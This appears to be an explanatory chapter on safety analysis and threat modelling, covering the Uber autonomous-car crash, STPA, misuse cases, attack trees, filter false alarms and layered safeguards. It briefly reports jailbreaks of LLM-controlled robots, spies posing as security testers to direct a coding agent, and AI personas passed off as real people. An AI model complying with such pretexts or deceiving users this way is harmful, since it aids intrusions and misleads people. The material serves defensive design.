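| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver took the wheel |

The software had a category for pedestrians, but its design did not account for a pedestrian trying to cross the road away from a crossing. It could predict such a path from a person's movements only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though it had detected her moving steadily across the road.

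Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the software would brake violently for things that weren't there. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents. During the delay, the software could check the danger or the safety driver could take over, but the car didn't warn the driver when the delay began. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact.

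Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority, so both problems could evidently be solved.

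The safety driver was the last protection. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

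She had broken a clear rule, so she was more than a "moral crumple zone". Still, Uber had designed a car that depended on her in an emergency and had done little to keep her attentive. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It seldom checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras, although the checks it did make had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year. As McGee's crash also suggests, people get worse at watching an automated system as it becomes more reliable.

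An STPA team could have started with the entry "the software does not brake while a person is crossing away from a marked crossing." Drawing the software and the driver on the same diagram would also have exposed the missing warning, because the driver was supposed to act on an emergency that only the software had detected. Although these problems are easier to see after a death, Uber had an unusually good chance of seeing them beforehand. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers regularly met people crossing between junctions. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for this, but the software did not allow for it. The company had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

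By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing at up to 25 mph, its software could predict pedestrians crossing at any point on the road, kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber had simulated the crash with a September version of the software. In the simulation, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

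### Analysing AI systems

The same questions apply to an AI agent, whose commands are actions such as sending an email or making a payment. The travel-booking agent from the discussion of intended use might fail to pay before a reservation expires, pay for the wrong date, or pay for one room twice because the hotel's website was slow to confirm the first payment. In the last case, the agent and the website could both be working as designed. Requiring the agent to check for an existing booking before each payment would address this problem.

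Researchers have begun to use STPA on the most advanced AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an existing sketch of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and concluded that STPA can find causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss. He also noted that the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks without describing in detail any structured method for finding hazards. One scenario is too little to establish how much STPA adds, but his criticism of the companies is reasonable, because outsiders cannot judge what a company has missed without knowing how it searched for hazards.

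STPA produces a great deal of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, to reduce engineers' workload and keep the records consistent. But engineers may stop checking the models' suggestions carefully, just as Uber's driver failed to watch the road.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool. The control structure includes the language model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call. The hazards identified include a report emailed with known errors in it, an unlogged call to the model, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. STPA's four standard types of unsafe command were enough to find them. None of these faults would injure anyone directly, but they could leave engineers confident in an analysis that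 had missed a lethal hazard.

### Unintended harm that developers can foresee

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. It separated malicious use from malfunctions, which it said could cause serious harm even when users intended none. Dobbe (2025) objects to this description in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Once developers know that a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee the harm, even if users cannot. Calling the harm "unintended" directs attention to the user's state of mind and may shift responsibility to people who could not realistically have spotted the fault.

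The word "malfunction" is accurate, and it usefully separates a careless accident from a crime. Nobody at Uber intended to kill a pedestrian, for example. But Dobbe is right that the word leaves out whether anyone could have expected the harm, which is what a designer most needs to know. A safety report could fix this by recording, for each malfunction, who knew about it and who could have prevented it.

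Dobbe also criticises treating reliability as safety. A facial recognition system can work reliably while someone uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast does not necessarily endanger a flight, because pilots get newer measurements on the way and train for sudden changes. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and procedures, so testing an AI model alone cannot show that it is safe.

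He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical jobs may need simpler models. This seems right for a hospital choosing software to set radiation doses, but it goes too far as a general conclusion. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every circumstance in which people will use it, but it can analyse the uses it advertises and the actions it lets the model take. It can leave the rest to the companies that build products on the model, which will need to know how the model tends to fail.

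### Whether the methods find more hazards

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause.

Keeping the accident secret makes the test fair because the analysts cannot work backwards from what happened. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and their summary does not give the number of analysts or scenarios. The people who used STPA may also have been more skilled or more enthusiastic. To separate the method's effect from that of its users, researchers would have to randomly assign similar teams to STPA, FMEA or no method, and ask outsiders to judge the results without knowing which team wrote them. Software that prompts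 developers to think about possible harms needs the same kind of trial, followed by a task that tests whether they foresee more harms once the prompts are gone.

A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better, because some entries will be trivial and a team reviewing 400 of them may overlook the one that matters. Finding more hazards also does not prove that a method prevents accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so researchers would have to follow many products for years to test this. Even then, the method might not be the reason for fewer accidents, since companies that choose a demanding method are probably more careful in other ways too.

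Acting on a hazard may be harder than finding it. Uber's trainers knew that people crossed between junctions, and AECL received a written recommendation for an independent check on the turntable, but neither company changed its machine in time. A team can check for this weakness by picking a few hazards from its analysis and looking for the code, device or procedure that deals with each one.

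## Working out who might misuse the system and how

Suppose the lid of the delivery robot fails to lock on one trip in 100,000. Across the fleet, that is about 36 failures a year, and usually nobody touches the lid, so a team looking for accidents would have little reason to worry. Then a thief discovers that the lock fails whenever someone tilts the robot just as it starts to reverse. That almost never happens by chance, but he can do it to every robot he finds.

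Accident records show how often a failure has happened by chance, so they are a poor guide to deliberate misuse. An attacker will look for the rare conditions that cause a failure and then repeat them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who found one line of attack that worked and used it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. One weakness can also expose many machines at once. Unlike a worn brake, which affects only one robot, a stolen password might unlock a whole fleet.

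Designers need a threat model as well as a hazard analysis. They list who might misuse the system, break each possible misuse into steps, mark the steps that the system makes easier, and decide which misuse to deal with first.

### Who might misuse the robot

For each person, the team records an aim, some idea of their skill and money, and the access they already have. The invented delivery company's list might begin like this:

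| Person | Aim | Skill and money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Steal the shopping | Little of either | Any robot on the pavement |
| Drug dealer | Get drugs into a building that searches visitors | Little skill, some money | An ordinary customer account |
| Former partner | Find out where someone now lives | Little of either | A shopping account the couple used to share |
| Technician in debt | Sell customers' addresses | Knows the system well | Workshop keys and maintenance software |
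| Intruder | Take over many robots | Skilled, or equipped with a good AI tool | The internet |

Access can make up for a lack of skill. The technician doesn't have to break into anything, and the former partner may only have to open an app. People can also buy access, since anyone who can afford a second-hand robot can take it apart at home and practise on it.

### Writing misuse cases

Software engineers often describe a planned system through use cases, which are short accounts of someone using it for a purpose. In 2000, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl introduced a hostile counterpart, the misuse case (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*). RIT's lecture slides, *Misuse Cases*, give an example in which the driver's use case is "drive the car" and the thief's misuse case is "steal the car".

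Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, define a misuse case as a function the system should not allow, or more fully, as a completed sequence of actions that results in a loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. They advise engineers to describe the ordinary uses first, because "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse." Engineers then add the likely misusers and look for ordinary functions those people could exploit. For example, a crook might overwhelm an online shop largely through features meant for customers.

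Suppose the delivery company is considering a new service in which customers send parcels to one another and robots carry them into the lobbies of buildings. One of those buildings is a hostel for people recovering from addiction, where staff search visitors' bags. A misuse case for the service, using some of the headings that Sindre and Opdahl propose, might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
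| Name | Send drugs past the front desk |
| Misuser profile | A dealer with a customer account and no technical skill |
| Basic path | The dealer books a delivery, the robot enters the lobby, staff wave it through, and a resident unlocks the lid |
| Assumptions | Staff do not search robots, and the account does not reveal who the dealer is |
| Worst case | A resident dies of an overdose and nobody learns who sent the drugs |
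| Prevention guarantee | No parcel reaches a resident without the check that a visitor's bag would get |

The assumptions are probably the most useful entry, because the misuse fails if any of them is false. Here the hostel could make one false by searching robots as well as bags, without changing the robot.

The guarantee leaves open how the company will meet it. Sindre and Opdahl treat "this must not happen" as a requirement and the method of preventing it as a later design decision, so that engineers don't settle on the first countermeasure they think of. They also point out that misuse cases help show what it will cost to secure a feature. A programmer might build the parcel service in a fortnight, but the company also has to pay to keep drugs out of the hostel, and may decide that the service isn't worth it.

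A full template has more than a dozen headings, which is a lot to fill in for an idea that may not be worth pursuing. Sindre and Opdahl suggest starting with a name and a brief description and adding detail later.

### Drawing an attack tree

An attack tree breaks a misuse case into steps. It looks like the fault tree in AECL's analysis of the Therac-25, except that the event at the top is something a person wants. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Under the goal come the different ways of reaching it, and under each way come the steps it requires. For the hostel, a simple tree might be:

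- Goal: drugs reach a resident
  - Send them by robot, which requires all of these steps:
    - Open an account under a false name
    - Load the parcel without anyone checking it
    - Get the robot past the desk unsearched
    - Have the resident collect the parcel
  - Or have a visitor carry them in
  - Or post them
  - Or pay a member of staff

Blocking any one step under "send them by robot" closes that route, but the dealer still has three others. So the team also needs to know how much the robot improves his chances.

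The team marks the steps where the system gives real help. The robot helps the dealer at the front desk, if staff are used to waving robots through, and lets the dealer stay at home while someone else discovers the parcel, but it doesn't help the dealer obtain drugs or find a customer. The same exercise works for AI models. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute, notes that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them.

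### Calculating what the robot adds

The harm that a system adds is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

added successes = (attempts with the robot × success rate with it) − (attempts without it × success rate without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that dealers make 200 attempts a year to get drugs into buildings like the hostel, and that 10% succeed using the robot, whereas 4% would succeed by other means. The robot then adds 12 successes a year, because there are 20 with it and there would have been 8 without it. A newspaper would probably blame the robot for all 20. The company might prefer to say that dealers always find a way in, but that is true of only 8 of the 20 successes.

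This assumes that the robot changes only the success rate. But a dealer who can stay at home runs less risk, so more people may try, though some dealers will keep to the methods they know.

| What happens when the service starts | Successes with the robot | Successes without it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 attempts move to the robot | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Half the attempts stay with other methods | 14 | 8 | 6 |
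| Attempts rise to 300, all by robot | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Attempts rise to 400, but the robot succeeds only 4% of the time | 16 | 8 | 8 |

When attempts rise to 300, 12 of the 22 extra successes come from a higher success rate on the original 200 attempts, and 10 come from the 100 new ones. In the last row, using the robot is no more likely to succeed than using a visitor's coat pocket, but the robot still doubles the number of successes. A team that compared only the success rates would conclude that the robot had no effect.

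The result depends heavily on the 4%, which is also the hardest figure to estimate because it describes what would happen without the service. If other methods succeed 8% of the time, the robot adds only 4 successes in the first row. The 10% will also change as dealers tell one another which front desks never look inside. If it rises to 30%, the same 200 attempts produce 60 successes, 52 more than without the robot. It is safer to publish a range and state which assumption affects it most.

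### Deciding which misuse comes first

Ranking by likelihood and severity works reasonably well for common misuse. The company can estimate how many bags of shopping thieves will take and what each one costs. But it has no record of intruders taking over the whole fleet, so it would have to multiply a guessed probability by an enormous harm, and the ranking would only reflect the guesser's expectations. The attack tree is a better guide here. If it shows that one stolen password is enough to steer 1,000 robots, that attack belongs near the top of the list even though nobody has tried it yet.

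Ranking potential misusers by expertise seems to work badly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and evasion, 35 for how much the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or potential impact. Skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of techniques a person used predicted the score about equally poorly.

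The kind of help people asked Claude for was a better sign of danger. Most wanted help preparing an attack, such as writing malicious software. The 54 who used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. These scores partly reflect Anthropic's own judgement of what might have happened, and the sample includes only people who were caught. Even so, they suggest that designers should first consider what help a person wants, and then how clever the person is.

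### Official guidance for AI developers

NIST's draft follows much the same order, but starts before the model exists. Developers forecast what a planned model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. Before training it, they write "threat profiles", each describing who is likely to misuse the model, the sequence of tasks involved, how useful the model would be for each task, and the harm that would result. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign government would use the ability to find software flaws differently. As in the delivery company example, developers then estimate the likelihood and impact of misuse, considering the tools that misusers already have and how many such people there might be.

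The draft acknowledges that a company may lack the expertise to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and that carrying out the whole plot as a test would be dangerous. It covers large general-purpose models but not smaller specialised ones, so it would probably not have applied to the drug-discovery model MegaSyn.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is voluntary and still a draft. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and the entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* in Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, still lists the agency as processing the comments. One likely reason for the delay is that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the work within days of the draft's release.

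The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It asks developers of the most powerful models to write risk scenarios for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Signing is optional, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with mandatory duties in the AI Act. NIST's draft gives more guidance on the people who might misuse a model, while the European code also covers a model that escapes human control without anyone misusing it. For robots, the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious third parties is more relevant.

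### An espionage campaign run through an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

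People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The agent did 80–90% of the work, including finding valuable databases, writing attack code, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

The spies told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was helping to test defences. A threat model for such an agent therefore needs to include spies who pose as honest consultants.

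Anthropic has given the only account of the campaign from inside the service, and it has some interest in presenting its agent as powerful and its safeguards as effective, since it sells both. But few companies would invent a story in which their product helps spies break into government agencies.

The agent probably made less difference to these spies than the 80–90% suggests. A state can hire hackers, so many of the attacks might have happened anyway, but more slowly. The agent may have made more difference to a lone French-speaking activist whom Anthropic reported on in September 2026. This person attacked 42 targets among European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14. Anthropic thinks the campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, the activist would have got inside almost none of the targets without the agent.

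The activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the accounts were in the victims' names. A threat model in which each account is used only by its owner would not have covered this.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. They gave an AI security tool only each product's name, supervised its work, and found 38 flaws. All the lawnmowers shared the same login details, which the team could use to reach 267 machines and send them commands. The other two robots accepted commands from nearby devices without checking who had sent them. This is alarming because one is strapped to a person's legs and the other may be attached to a window above a pavement, although the researchers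 did not try to injure anyone.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the tool, argue that AI has made it possible to find security flaws in hours that used to take months of specialised research. Their own comparison casts some doubt on this, because a separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours with similar results. The robots may have been easy to attack, and the researchers say the flaws reflect a lack of attention to security during development. Either way, a manufacturer can no longer assume that an attacker needs rare expertise.

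More expensive robots have security problems too. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, had some sophisticated protection but could still leak data or serve as a base for attacking other systems. In *SoK* (2025), Surve, Shabtai and Elovici matched 39 known attacks on humanoids with 35 defences and gave several platforms security scores between 39.9% and 79.5%. They warn that an attack on one component can spread harm through the rest of the robot.

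In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which authorises communications equipment for sale in the US, began refusing most new models of foreign-made mobile robot, after security agencies warned that hostile actors could spy through them or commandeer them. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, each supplied more than 5,000, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). A threat model can reasonably include a foreign government that can put pressure on a manufacturer. But the ban doesn't cover models that the FCC has already approved, and it doesn't address security flaws in American robots, such as using the same password on every unit.

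People can also manipulate robots that take instructions through a language model into doing harm. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania got three robot systems, including a commercial robot dog, to accept dangerous tasks that the underlying models should have refused. NIST's draft describes such refusals as brittle because a model will often comply when someone rewords the request. Designers should therefore assume that some users will get past the refusals, and consider what the robot could physically do next.

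### People missing from the list

Many people who misuse a system are more ordinary than the brilliant stranger in a distant country that teams tend to imagine. In April 2026 Anthropic found an app studio running more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas on the apps, presented as real people, talked to at least 25,000 users. A threat model built around hackers would not have covered the studio, which needed business skills more than hacking. Each conversation also looked like harmless role-play when read alone.

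Insiders are easy to forget because the people drawing up the list work with them. In its draft, NIST tells developers to consider staff who might act maliciously or help an outsider, and researchers have proposed adding insiders to the notation for misuse cases. At the delivery company, the technician can see where customers live and knows which robots have faulty locks. The team can discuss this without accusing anyone by asking what harm a person in each job could do.

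Abusive partners are even harder to notice, because they often have legitimate access. A woman who has left a violent man may forget that he still knows the password to their old shopping account. When she orders groceries to her new flat, the app shows him the address and tracks the delivery on a map. A security test that looks for break-ins would pass the system, because he logged in with the correct password. The team will find the problem only if it writes a misuse case such as "find where a former partner lives" and follows it through the app.

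Even a good list of likely misusers and their methods goes out of date. The share of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Misusers also change their methods when they are stopped. When Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, its operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude was likely to refuse.

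NIST's draft asks developers to plan how they will add new threat profiles. It makes more sense to review the list whenever the system gains a feature, a new kind of customer or a more capable model, and whenever a safeguard works, though an annual review is better than nothing. If the hostel starts searching robots, for example, the next dealer may ask a resident to meet the robot round the corner, and the 10% in last year's calculation will no longer apply.

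## Choosing safeguards and working out what they achieve

By this stage the delivery company has listed the accidents it wants to prevent and the people who might misuse its robots. Its engineers will suggest more safeguards than it can afford, so it has to decide which kinds to try first and estimate how much harm each would prevent.

### Design first, warnings last

Keyence's *3-step Method* sets out the order of preference from ISO 12100 that machinery designers follow. They first try to remove or reduce a hazard through the design of the machine itself. If some danger remains, they add guards and protective devices. Finally, they provide instructions and warnings for any danger still left.

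In an earlier edition of the standard, ISO (2003) based this order on experience. A feature of the machine itself will probably keep working, but "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated", and people may not follow instructions. Kenji Urada, for example, climbed over an intact fence. A weaker or slower arm would have been less dangerous to him however he got in. Safeguards also differ in quality. The software AECL relied on in the Therac-25 was a weaker safeguard than the mechanical interlocks it replaced.

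For an AI agent, the equivalent is to remove a permission, then add a check, then instruct the user.

| Step | Delivery robot | Travel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reduce the hazard | Fit a motor that cannot drive the robot faster than 6 km/h | Give the agent a prepaid card instead of access to the company's bank account |
| Guard against it | Fit a sensor that stops the robot when someone is in its way | Hold any payment over £500 until a person approves it |
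| Warn | Tell shop staff not to overload the robot | Tell employees to check the dates before they approve a booking |

The comparison is imperfect because an administrator can restore a permission with one click, which isn't possible with a motor. Permissions also overlap. An agent without an email tool can still send email if it can open a webmail site in a browser, so the team has to check what the remaining permissions allow in combination. Telling the agent "never spend more than £500" is closer to a warning than to a design change, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction or be persuaded to break it.

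### Speed, energy and delivery time

Limiting speed and force counts as safe design, according to IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks*. The benefit is easy to calculate for the invented delivery robot, using the formula for the energy of a moving object:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

At 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second, the 35 kg robot carries about 49 joules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had fallen 14 cm. At 3 km/h it carries about 12 joules, a quarter as much, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Halving the robot's weight at 6 km/h would only halve the energy.

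These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they can't show whether a collision will injure someone. That also depends on whether a padded bumper or a metal corner makes contact, and whether it hits an adult's shin or a toddler's head.

The slower robot takes 20 minutes instead of 10 to reach a house 1 km away. Over ten return trips a day, it spends an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes on the pavement. The company would probably need more robots, and people would meet them more often, so the number of collisions could rise even though each one would be milder.

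Slowing down only near people adds much less time. If the robot does this for a tenth of the route, each kilometre takes one extra minute. But it relies on a sensor to detect people, so it is a guard and can fail as other guards can.

Slowing the robot down can also create a hazard when it crosses a road. At half speed it needs 9.2 seconds to clear the 7-metre road from the hazard analysis, and the gap it needs in 50 km/h traffic grows from 64 metres to 128. The team should therefore reduce the speed on crowded pavements and keep it at 6 km/h on crossings.

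### Robots that fall over when they stop

A wheeled robot on level ground can usually make itself safe by braking and cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid that cuts its power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot that can work near people without the barriers earlier models needed. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting presumably helps because the robot then has less far to fall.

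All of these features are guards or warnings, and they work only if the robot detects the person in time. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk near people. Under the usual order of preference, anyone choosing a robot for a warehouse with flat floors should first consider whether it needs legs.

The standard ISO 10218-2 now includes limits on the force and pressure of collisions between workers and the industrial robot arms that share their space, according to the website Humanoid Liability. These limits help if a humanoid's hand bumps into someone, but limiting the strength of its arm doesn't soften the impact if the whole machine falls.

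Standards for self-balancing robots are unfinished. BSI, the British standards body, explains why existing standards do not fully cover these machines. The standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and the one for personal care robots does not cover factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a committee draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025.

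Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For homes, ISO is revising its older standard on personal care robots. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the proposed update covers how to identify hazards but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. China already has a national standard for humanoids, according to the trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*. Elsewhere, a company that wants to sell a humanoid for the home will mostly have to choose its own limits and be ready to justify them.

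### Safeguards against misuse

Developers have several ways to make deliberate misuse harder:

- Refusals: the developer trains a model to decline harmful requests. This is cheap, but users can often get round it by rewording the request.
- Automatic filters: a separate program examines requests or answers, then blocks the suspicious ones, sends them to a person or passes them to a weaker model.
- Identity checks: the company finds out who its customers are. A criminal with someone else's account can pass, as the activist with stolen access keys did.
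- Tiered access: everyone gets the ordinary product, and only customers who pass further checks get its more dangerous abilities.
- Technical limits: the product restricts what anybody can do with it. For example, the robot might refuse to unlock inside the hostel until the front desk has inspected the parcel.

Technical limits are the closest of these safeguards to safe design because they work without anyone guessing what the customer intends, but they slightly inconvenience every honest customer. The other safeguards require someone to judge which customers or requests to trust, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

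### Why most of a filter's alarms are false

As an illustration, suppose the delivery company receives 3.65 million orders a year, of which 200 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Orders | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Honest | 3,649,800 | 1% | About 36,500 |

Only about one flag in 193 is correct. Staff would see around 100 flags a day but find a malicious order only every other day, so they would soon expect each flag to be a mistake and might stop checking carefully.

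Making the filter catch every malicious order would barely help, since only one flag in 184 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, making about one flag in 20 correct. The company could also use the filter only where misuse is likely. If all 200 malicious orders were among 20,000 parcels going to buildings like the hostel, the same filter would raise 190 correct flags and 198 false ones.

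The right response to a flag depends on these odds. Cancelling 36,500 orders from honest customers to stop 190 bad ones would infuriate those customers, and reporting them all to the police would be much worse. Asking a receptionist to look inside the parcel takes a minute and accuses nobody, so the company can reasonably do it even when most flags are wrong.

### Adding a second safeguard

If a filter misses 10% of malicious orders and a receptionist misses 10% of those that reach the desk, only 1% get through both:

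0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a malicious order that gets past the filter is no harder for the receptionist to spot than any other. If the receptionist instead misses half of the malicious orders that pass the filter, 5% get through, which is 10 out of 200 instead of 2.

Attackers make it more likely that safeguards will fail together. A dealer who disguises a parcel as birthday chocolates may fool both the filter that reads the description and the receptionist who glances at the box. Two filters that learned from the same examples probably miss more of the same attacks than a filter and a person do. It makes sense to choose safeguards that rely on different evidence, such as the account's history and the contents of the parcel. The team should also measure how many of the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past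 the next, since testing each separately would not reveal a shared weakness.

A safeguard that blocks most attempts at misuse can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing an account after a clear attempt at misuse may therefore achieve more than adding another filter, provided the person can't quickly open a new account.

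Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If two independent filters each wrongly flag 1% of honest orders, and the company blocks any order that either one flags, it will block nearly 73,000 honest orders a year.

### The pledge not to arm robots

ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* is an open letter from October 2022 in which six robotics companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The companies were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

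Unitree, which also sells cheap robot dogs, had already seen how hard this would be. Two months earlier, a robot that looked like its Go1 had appeared at a Moscow arms fair carrying a rocket launcher. The South China Morning Post (2022) reported that Unitree could not trace the sale and blamed resellers.

Two years after the pledge, Chinese state television showed Unitree robots carrying assault rifles in an exercise with Cambodian forces, according to Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of another Unitree model appeared in joint military drills in 2026. In August 2025 Unitree said that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all such modifications. The US Department of Defense nevertheless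 put Unitree on a list of Chinese military companies in February 2026.

Sun, a policy analyst, thinks that Unitree "isn't really lying". He argues that tax incentives, state honours and sales to universities bring civilian robots to the Chinese military without the company having to choose this. That plausibly explains the modifications, but not what happened to the promised customer reviews. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China recorded that it was buying a Unitree product for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen that document. But the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) says the university was known for weapons research, so its name alone should have prompted questions.

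Outsiders may never learn whether Unitree asked any. Kharon, an investigative firm, points out that new Chinese rules restrict what companies can say about the military. Reviewing every buyer would also be difficult for a company whose Go2 robot dog costs $1,600 (Martina, 2026, *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*). A load limit would not solve the problem, because a robot that can carry a camera can carry a small weapon of the same weight.

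Another weakness of the pledge is that it doesn't bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics, which sells robots to the US and allied militaries and doesn't dictate how they use them. The pledge's exception for governments also leaves room for armed police robots. Guariglia (2026) warns in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans have no law protecting them from such robots.

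The signatories admitted that their promise was not enough and asked for laws. Boston Dynamics has since backed a Massachusetts bill against making, selling or using armed robots. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) lists exceptions in the bill for the National Guard, defence contractors and some police work. The state's House passed the bill 155 to 1 in May 2026. At the end of August, a month after the formal session was due to end, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still showed it with a Senate committee. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would restrict the police too much.

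### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. Anthropic instead offered the model to a limited group of partners for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. By 22 May the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*.

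On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. A small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

The software developer Willison (2026) supported the April restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although he expected such abilities to spread before long. On that view, the restriction gave defenders time to repair their software. That time was less useful to small software projects outside the programme, which could not use the model to check their own code.

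The June release drew criticism for its speed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic said it had improved the safeguards until they were "robust enough for a general release", and warned that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

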